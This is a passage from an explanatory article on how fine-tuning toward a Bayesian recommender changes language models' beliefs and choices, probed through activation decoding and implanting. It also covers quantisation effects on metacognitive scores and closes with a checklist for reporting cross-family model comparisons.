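The researchers also shuffled the order of the evidence and replaced some of the user's choices with random ones. Both models reacted sensibly, since order made no significant difference and three random choices lowered their agreement with the Bayesian. The Bayesian-trained model also made more reasonable mistakes. When it was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Bayesian's second choice and 17% to its last choice, compared with 48% and 26% for the answer-trained model.

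Both models gave their chosen flight an average probability of more than 70%, whereas the Bayesian's figure was 46%. The 46% comes from a formula that turns the flights' expected values into choice probabilities. It isn't the chance that the user will prefer the flight, so the gap doesn't mean that the models were overconfident.

To measure the models' internal beliefs, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read the user's preferences from each model's activations before the final choice. These beliefs were closer to the Bayesian's in the Bayesian-trained model than in the answer-trained model. But the answer-trained model had also learned a good deal about the user, since its error was lower than the 0.66 or so that would come from treating all preferences as equally likely. The classifiers recovered almost nothing from the original Gemma.

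A model might represent a belief without using it, so the researchers tested this by implanting new beliefs. They averaged a model's activations over 500 cases in which the Bayesian was especially sure of a preference, such as one for short flights, and mixed that average into the activations in other cases. The new belief should sometimes change the recommendation and sometimes leave it unchanged. The score in the table averages the model's success in these two situations, so a model that never changes its recommendation gets 0.5. The Bayesian-trained model usually responded correctly, but the answer-trained model hardly responded. Random activations of the same size had almost no effect.

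To test how well each model turned its beliefs into choices, the researchers applied the ideal Bayesian's exact decision rule to the beliefs they had decoded. This raised agreement by only 2 points for the Bayesian-trained model, so that model was already making nearly full use of its beliefs. The gain was 9 points for the answer-trained model, whose recommendations left more of its information about the user unused.

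They also exchanged beliefs between the models:

| Model that makes the choice | With its own implanted beliefs | With the other model's |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian-trained | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Answer-trained | 0.52 | 0.61 |

Better beliefs helped the answer-trained model, but it still didn't match the Bayesian-trained model. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that Bayesian training improved both the model's beliefs and how it used them. Exchanging activations between the models provides weaker evidence for this than it appears to, because fine-tuning may have changed how each model encodes a preference, so activations from one may not fit the other perfectly. The researchers also chose the layers and tokens for the implants using the Bayesian-trained model, which may have disadvantaged the answer-trained one.

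### What the experiment adds, and where it stops

Both versions of Gemma have the same size, tokeniser and pretraining. Parameter count and pretraining data therefore can't explain a difference between them, although they could explain a correlation between benchmark scores and coherence. The experiment shows that changing the training signal alone can change how a model uses evidence. It also distinguishes a model with poor beliefs from one that uses good beliefs poorly, which a benchmark score can't do.

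The study doesn't show that larger models handle evidence better, because it didn't vary model size. The researchers used a single, highly structured task on which both models had trained, and their three starting models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. It is still unclear whether Bayesian training helps with ordinary evidence, such as a news report.

Bayesian training improved agreement in the other two starting models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but implanted beliefs had a smaller effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen. Giving the decoded beliefs to the exact rule also helped both versions of Qwen about equally, by 7 points for the Bayesian-trained version and 6 for the other. The evidence that Bayesian training improves behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence about how it does so.

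### Changing a model without training it

Quantisation stores a model's parameters with fewer bits, which saves memory and usually reduces accuracy slightly. An evaluator can use it to change a model while keeping its training the same.

Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16-bit precision and in a compressed format that uses between five and six bits per parameter. He calculated the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ for four subjects. Arts and literature had the lowest ratio in the compressed format (0.61) and the highest at 16 bits (1.54), and the rank correlation between the two sets of ratios was zero. When ranked by ROC area, the subjects were in the same order in both formats.

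These ratios are probably weak evidence about self-knowledge, because the questions were open-ended, as in Cacioli's larger study, and every d′ was below 1. The matching order of ROC areas is also weak evidence of stability, because the areas at 16 bits ranged only from 0.643 to 0.680, and each has a standard error of about 0.02 with 600 to 950 questions per subject.

Cacioli planned to find the subject with the lowest ratio and train the model to judge its answers better in that subject. He chose science based on tests of the compressed model, but evaluated the training at 16 bits, where science had one of the highest ratios even before training. Someone who compares a compressed model from one family with a full-precision model from another could make a similar mistake. Testing one model at both precisions shows how much compression changes the scores. But quantisation may change knowledge,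 noise and reasoning all at once, so this test can't show which of them affected a score.

### A checklist for reporting a cross-family comparison

- Name the exact version and size of each model, and state its numerical precision and whether it is a base or post-trained model.
- Use the same prompts, answer format and confidence scale for every model, and repeat the main result in a second format.
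- Explain how the confidence measure treats answers that contain several tokens.
- Report what each developer has published about overlap between its training data and the test, even if that is nothing.
- Publish every model's accuracy, average confidence and calibration or updating score, so that readers can compare models within a family.
- Give the slope within each family beside the pooled slope, and say how many families and models each estimate includes.
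- Calculate uncertainty by family, and show whether the result survives when you leave out each family in turn.
- If you control for a capability score, list its benchmarks and report its correlation with the score you are studying.
- If the models practised first, describe the material and give accuracy and confidence scores from before and after.
- Say whether the conclusion concerns models as people will use them, models after equal preparation, or the effect of one change to a single model.
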